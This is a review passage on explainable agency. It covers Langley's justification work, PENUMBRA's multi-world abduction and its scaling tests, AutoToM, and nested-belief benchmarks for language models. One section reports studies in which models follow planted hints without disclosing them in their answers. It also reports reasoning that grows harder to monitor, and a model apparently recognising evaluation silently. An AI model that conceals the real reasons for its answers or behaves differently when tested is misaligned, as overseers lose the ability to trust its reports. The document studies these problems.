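Other researchers built a similar system that year. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019) adopts Langley's definition and describes an agent whose norms are rules in temporal logic, a logic for stating what must hold over time. The agent justifies its choices by citing those rules in ordinary language. Compared with baseline explanations, its answers made the agent easier for people to understand and increased their trust that it would follow norms in a principled way. This is good evidence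 that such justifications are useful, but the study did not test the hypothesis that two separately built abilities will produce them when combined.

Langley later wrote "From Explainable to Justified Agency", the opening chapter of *Explainable Agency in Artificial Intelligence Research and Practice*, edited by Silvia Tulli and David Aha. The book uses the 2017 conception of explainable agency and distinguishes it from interpretable machine learning, which usually helps experts understand a trained model. It also recommends evaluating explanations in studies with human participants.

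### Real reasons and plausible ones

Langley also argued in his 2019 paper that an agent's explanation must give genuine insight into why it acted, rather than a plausible story made up afterwards. He concluded that "opaque policies induced from large training sets will not suffice."

The hospital example shows why he insisted on this. A driver who sped because he enjoys speeding could tell the same story about his friend. If plausibility were enough, anyone who could think of a good excuse could justify what they did. Langley acknowledged that people's accounts of their decisions are seldom perfect, so he was asking more of machines than of people. That is reasonable because a designer can make an agent record its reasons as it acts.

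Rule-based programs meet this demand fairly well, because their graphs show the steps the programs took. But those steps can rely on bad rules. PHOS had a complete chain of support for many of its wrong answers about the pooled passages, and a report based on that chain would have accurately described how it reached them. PHOS also chose among options partly at random, so the true reason it used one rule rather than another would sometimes be chance.

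The claim about opaque policies is easier to test now than in 2019. Many language models generate a passage of reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before the answer. It looks like the record Langley wanted, and researchers call it faithful if it reflects what led to the answer.

One way to check whether a chain of thought is faithful is to add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key that points to one of the options. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention it. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, Chen and colleagues had earlier found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Young gave 498 questions with six kinds of hint to 12 models with publicly available weights. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9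 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across all models, it was lowest, at 35.5 percent, for hints that pointed to an earlier answer. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than size did, which suggests that developers can influence it.

The results are worse for the final answer, which is all that many users see. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases where a model had chosen the wrong option suggested by a hint, and searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words related to the hint.

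| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Both reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |

In 92.5 percent of cases, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the best score in Young's other study, mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer. Its reasoning therefore revealed its real reasons fairly well, and its answers did so very poorly.

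These figures are rough. A search for words misses paraphrases and can count "source" or "pattern" when a model uses them for something unrelated to the hint. Some models would have chosen the same wrong option without the hint, and in those cases they had nothing to disclose. When Young applied three methods of judging faithfulness to the same cases, the overall rates differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning even on standard questions with no planted hints, including cases where a model used different lines of argument to give the same answer to contradictory questions. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

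Langley was right that a learned system's account of itself is not enough, since a person reading one chain of thought cannot tell whether it left out the deciding factor. But his wording was too absolute. If a model mentions the hint in nine out of ten cases, its explanation often gives a real reason, though this isn't guaranteed.

The written reasoning may become less useful as models improve. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. His team at Anthropic is therefore working on tools that examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

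*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, which translates activations into English. The researchers trained two copies of a language model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so a description has to carry information about the activation, but nothing directly rewards it for being faithful or easy to understand. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model had apparently recognised that it was being tested without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues corroborated these findings with other methods.

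These descriptions are a separate system's inferences about the model, unlike the episodic memory that Langley proposed. They resemble UMBRA's graph, which is an inference about the medic, and they can be wrong even when they sound convincing. Lindsey writes that it has become more urgent to evaluate, improve and deploy techniques that inspect activations.

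## Holding several explanations at once, from 2019

Suppose an observer learns that Abe has some cash and Bob has a car, and later that Abe has the car. Abe may have bought it or taken it by threatening Bob. UMBRA could not have withdrawn whichever explanation it inferred first. In 2019 Langley and Meadows presented PENUMBRA, which can hold both explanations and drop one when a new fact contradicts it. In *Scaling Challenges in Explanatory Reasoning*, Langley and Sridharan (2021) used the car example to explain PENUMBRA and then tested how well it handles larger problems.

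### Separate worlds

PENUMBRA stores two kinds of knowledge. Definitions are rules like UMBRA's. Constraints are sets of relations that cannot all be true at once, such as buying and stealing the same item.

In a simplified version of the example, the definition of a purchase has four conditions: the buyer has money, the seller has the item, the buyer pays the seller, and the buyer later has the item. A robbery has three: the owner has the item, the robber threatens the owner, and the robber later has the item. PENUMBRA can apply either definition by assuming one condition. If it applies both, its working memory contains a purchase and a robbery of the same car, which violates the constraint. PENUMBRA then closes the world that contains both and creates two new ones.

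| Belief | Kind | Purchase world | Theft world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abe had cash | Observed | Yes | Yes |
| Bob had the car | Observed | Yes | Yes |
| Abe later had the car | Observed | Yes | Yes |
| Abe paid Bob | Abduced | Yes | No |
| Abe threatened Bob | Abduced | No | Yes |
| Abe bought the car | Derived | Yes | No |
| Abe stole the car | Derived | No | Yes |

Observed beliefs come from outside the program, abduced beliefs are default assumptions, and derived beliefs are the heads of definitions the program has applied. PENUMBRA records which definition produced each belief. When it removes the robbery from the purchase world, it can therefore also remove the threat, which it had assumed only to support the robbery.

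If the observer then hears that Abe gave Bob the money, the theft account contradicts the facts and only the purchase remains. But unless someone has given PENUMBRA a constraint such as "robbers do not pay their victims", the program would keep both worlds.

PENUMBRA stores each belief once and marks it with the worlds in which it does not hold, rather than copying its whole memory for each world. The three observations in the table hold in both worlds, so they need no marks, and any conclusion the program draws from them alone is added to both worlds in one step. This avoids the most duplication when the competing explanations largely agree.

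### Two kinds of abduction

Langley and Meadows call PENUMBRA's method associative abduction, to distinguish it from the more common derivational abduction. Derivational programs, such as Gordon's for the triangle questions, look for assumptions from which the observations follow.

In associative abduction, the program starts from both observations and assumptions and explains them by fitting them into something larger. For example, Abe's cash, Bob's car and an assumed payment together make a purchase. Langley and Sridharan compare this to "guilt by association". AbRA and UMBRA also worked this way. The standard is looser than in derivational abduction because facts can fit a definition by coincidence, so it is more important that the program can detect a contradiction and withdraw the explanation.

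### The inference cycle

On each cycle, PENUMBRA chooses one belief as its focus and looks up the constraints that mention that kind of belief. If one of them is violated, the program closes the inconsistent worlds and splits them as in the car example. Otherwise it looks up definitions with a condition that matches the focus, chooses one and applies it. When it runs out of beliefs to focus on, it takes in the next observation.

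The focus limits the work in each cycle, but PENUMBRA can overlook a contradiction in an active world until one of the beliefs involved becomes the focus.

Langley and Meadows demonstrated PENUMBRA on plan understanding and on parsing, which means working out a sentence's grammatical structure. In parsing, the words are the observations, the grammar supplies the definitions, and each possible structure has its own world. In these demonstrations, the program built plausible explanations as observations arrived, made assumptions when needed, revised beliefs after contradictions, and kept track of competing explanations. They showed that the mechanism works, but not that it would stay fast with more knowledge or more competing explanations.

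### The cost of choosing a rule

People do not usually think more slowly as they become experts, although they have more knowledge to search. Langley and Sridharan wanted to know whether PENUMBRA has the same property. They concentrated on the choice of a definition, the most expensive part of the cycle, and derived a formula for the time it takes:

T_D = k × D_P × (B_P + 1)^(A_D − 1)

- T_D is the time per cycle to choose a definition.
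- k is a constant that includes the time to evaluate each candidate.
- D_P is the average number of definitions in which a given predicate (a type of relation, such as "has" or "pays") appears.
- B_P is the average number of beliefs in memory with the same predicate.
- A_D is the average number of conditions in a definition.

The focus belief fills one condition of a definition. Each of the other A_D − 1 conditions can match any of B_P beliefs or remain unmatched, which gives B_P + 1 options, and the options for different conditions multiply. With three relevant definitions, four beliefs per predicate and three conditions per definition, there are 3 × 5 × 5 = 75 candidates. A fourth condition per definition raises the number to 375. The "unmatched" option lets PENUMBRA make assumptions, so some of these candidates arise only because the system reasons abductively.

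The formula does not include the total number of definitions. PENUMBRA indexes definitions by predicate, so a thousand extra rules about cooking should not slow its reasoning about cars, provided the two sets of rules use different predicates.

Langley and Sridharan tested the formula on artificial rules and beliefs, with 30 runs for each condition.

| What they varied | Range | Predicted effect on time | Result |
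|---|---|---|---|
| Total number of definitions | 6 to 48 | None | Roughly flat |
| Definitions per predicate | 2 to 10 | Linear growth | Roughly linear growth |
| Conditions per definition | 2 to 8 | Exponential growth | Accelerating growth, as predicted |
| Beliefs per predicate | 1 to 5 | Polynomial growth | Roughly linear growth |

The first three predictions held, and the fourth result was better than predicted. The margin is unclear because these definitions have six conditions in the paper's text but three in the caption to its graph. When the number of beliefs per predicate rises from one to five, the formula implies a 243-fold increase with six conditions and a ninefold increase with three.

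A designer can limit the exponential growth by splitting long definitions. With four beliefs per predicate, a definition with seven conditions has 5⁶ = 15,625 candidate matches. If the designer moves four of the conditions into a smaller definition and uses its head as a condition of the larger one, each definition has four conditions and 125 candidate matches. The growth that comes from having more beliefs per predicate is harder to control, because beliefs accumulate during a long run. The experiment tested no more than five beliefs per predicate. The experimenters also let PENUMBRA apply a definition only when all its conditions matched. It still had to consider partial matches, but it never added an assumption that could set off further inferences.

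### Finding the best explanation first

The second set of experiments used the sentence "A dog chased the cat with a stick on the roof", which has five possible structures under a small grammar. For example, the stick may belong to the cat, or the dog may be using it. People take little or no extra time to understand sentences with more possible structures. Langley and Sridharan predicted that PENUMBRA, given good heuristics, would likewise find the best explanation in the same number of steps regardless of the number of alternatives.

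They gave each grammatical rule a score and defined the best explanation as the one whose rules had the highest average score. One heuristic made PENUMBRA focus on its newest beliefs, so that it would develop one explanation before turning to another. The other made it apply the highest-scoring rule. They then restricted the grammar to allow fewer structures and counted the steps.

This prediction failed. The number of steps grew slowly with the number of alternatives, but at about the same rate when Langley and Sridharan replaced either heuristic with random choice. They concluded that the heuristics were no better than chance. Constraint violations arose mid-run and disrupted the plan of finishing one explanation at a time. The scores also gave little guidance, because the best structure averaged 0.726 and the next two 0.721.

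The failure mattered little here, because finding all the structures took only slightly more steps than finding the best one. The structures share most of their phrases, and PENUMBRA infers each shared phrase only once. That advantage would shrink if the rival explanations had little in common, as two accounts of a person's motives might.

Langley and Sridharan proposed testing PENUMBRA next on tasks that require assumptions, including the Monroe plans and the Triangle-COPA questions. Langley's later papers at the main AI conferences are on other subjects. The ML Anthology, an index of such papers, lists work on human-like learning (2022), scientific discovery (2024) and learning task knowledge for planning (2025), but it does not cover *Advances in Cognitive Systems*, where the first PENUMBRA paper appeared. *Abstract Models of Human-AI Teams* (Langley and MacLellan, 2025) is his later work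 closest to this topic. It simulates each team member as a token moving through a sequence of tasks. The simulation can predict how long a team will take and how likely it is to succeed, but it does not infer anyone's goals from their actions.

### Bayesian inverse planning

PENUMBRA's worlds have no probabilities, so it can hold the purchase and the theft side by side without judging which is likelier. Bayesian inverse planning, which Chris Baker and colleagues described in 2009, makes that judgment. It assumes that people act rationally given their goals and beliefs, and reasons backwards from what they did:

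P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose nine in ten people in Abe's position meant to buy the car and one in ten meant to steal it. Abe then drives off without waiting for the car's papers, which 5 percent of buyers and 90 percent of thieves would do. The purchase gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and the theft 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so theft is now twice as likely as purchase. Leaving without the papers contradicts neither account, so PENUMBRA would keep both worlds unchanged. Bayesian inverse planning can use such weak evidence, but someone has to supply the possible goals and all the probabilities.

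Researchers used to do this by hand for each type of problem. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) automated it with a language model in *AutoToM*. Given a story, the language model selects the relevant mental states, proposes a few possible values for each and estimates the probabilities that connect them. AutoToM then calculates the probability of each answer. If the result is too uncertain, the program adds another mental state or an earlier event and recalculates, with a small penalty for each addition.

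In one story, a monkey damages a florist's roses without her knowledge, and she starts making a bouquet with them. AutoToM's first model left out her actions and gave a probability of 0.50 that she believed the roses were fresh. The program therefore added her action and goal, because a florist who wants a beautiful bouquet would not knowingly use damaged roses.

Across five sets of questions about mental states, AutoToM averaged 80.9 percent, compared with 63.4 percent for GPT-4o, the language model it used internally. Versions with hand-specified models averaged 82.7 percent, so specifying the models automatically lowered the average by less than two points. But the language model sometimes generated irrelevant hypotheses or poor probability estimates, and AutoToM cannot recover the true explanation if the language model never generates it. PENUMBRA likewise cannot find the true explanation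 if nobody has written the necessary rule.

### Language models and nested beliefs

GPT-4o is now old, and newer models do much better on many tasks. According to You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, they still have trouble with beliefs about beliefs. Researchers usually measure the difficulty of such questions by counting the people in the chain, which is two for "Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is?" But if Amy and Ben watched the cake's last move together, that one event answers the question. If Ben left before the last move and Amy knows it, one event determines what Amy believes and an earlier one determines what she thinks Ben believes.

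You et al. counted how many separate events each question required. In Hi-ToM, a widely used test, only 2.5 percent of the questions with four people in the chain required four events. AutoToM's score of 72.5 percent on Hi-ToM is therefore weak evidence that it can handle deeply nested beliefs, even though its method allows any depth.

They then wrote 1,000 questions in which every step depends on a different event, and asked four current models to answer without extended thinking.

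| Model | One person | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 42.5% | 16.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 14.0% |

Extended thinking raised the average to 60.5 percent for chains of four and 57.9 percent for chains of five. Human participants got about 9 percent of these longer questions right, but they could not reread the stories, so the comparison favours the models. In two smaller models that the researchers examined more closely, at least half of the wrong answers to four-person questions were correct answers to a shorter chain, meaning the models had followed part of the chain and stopped.

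The researchers' remedy, HOPTRACE, has a language model read the story once and record who saw or heard each event and who knew that those people had seen or heard it. An ordinary program then works through the chain, finding the latest record that supports each step. With extended thinking, this raised accuracy to 83.2 percent for chains of four and 85.8 percent for chains of five. On a subset of 90 questions, accuracy rose from 73.1 to 100 percent when the researchers replaced the model's records with correct ones, so all the errors on that subset came from turning the story into records. Langley's group did that step by hand in the fable and reading experiments, so the high scores there don't measure the part that was harder for HOPTRACE.

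### How the approaches compare

| | PENUMBRA | AutoToM | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of knowledge | Hand-written definitions and constraints | A language model's training, within a framework of goals, beliefs and observations | Training |
| Rival hypotheses | Separate worlds, closed by contradictions | Probabilities over a short list, updated by evidence | No separate store, though it can discuss alternatives in its text |
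| Nested beliefs | None in the 2021 description | Any depth in principle | Possible, but unreliable in long chains |
| What a person can inspect | Every rule, assumption and world | The hypotheses and probabilities, but not how the language model arrived at them | Its written reasoning, which may omit its real reasons |

PENUMBRA is a step back from UMBRA in representing nested beliefs. In the language that Langley and Sridharan describe, a belief relates constants or placeholders, as in "Abe has the car", so it cannot be about another belief. PENUMBRA could therefore consider two accounts of what Abe did, but it could not represent two accounts of what Bob thinks Abe wants. An adviser in conversation would often need to represent such accounts.

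Language models' greatest advantage is their knowledge. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) compares them with older rule-based systems and finds that they gain enormously from training, although people can't read their billions of numbers the way they can read rules. A trained language model can already suggest that Bob might have lent Abe the car or given it to him, but PENUMBRA can't generate either explanation until someone writes a definition for it.

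HOPTRACE has some of both advantages, since a language model does the reading and a person can check which event supports each step of an answer. But it does only part of what PENUMBRA does, because its records leave out uncertainty and beliefs that an observer must infer from indirect evidence. It could track who knows that Abe has the car but could not work out how he got it. AutoToM can weigh possible explanations of this kind, but its probabilities come from a language model that nobody can inspect in the same way. None of these systems combines a language model's knowledge with PENUMBRA's record of which assumptions each rival explanation depends on.
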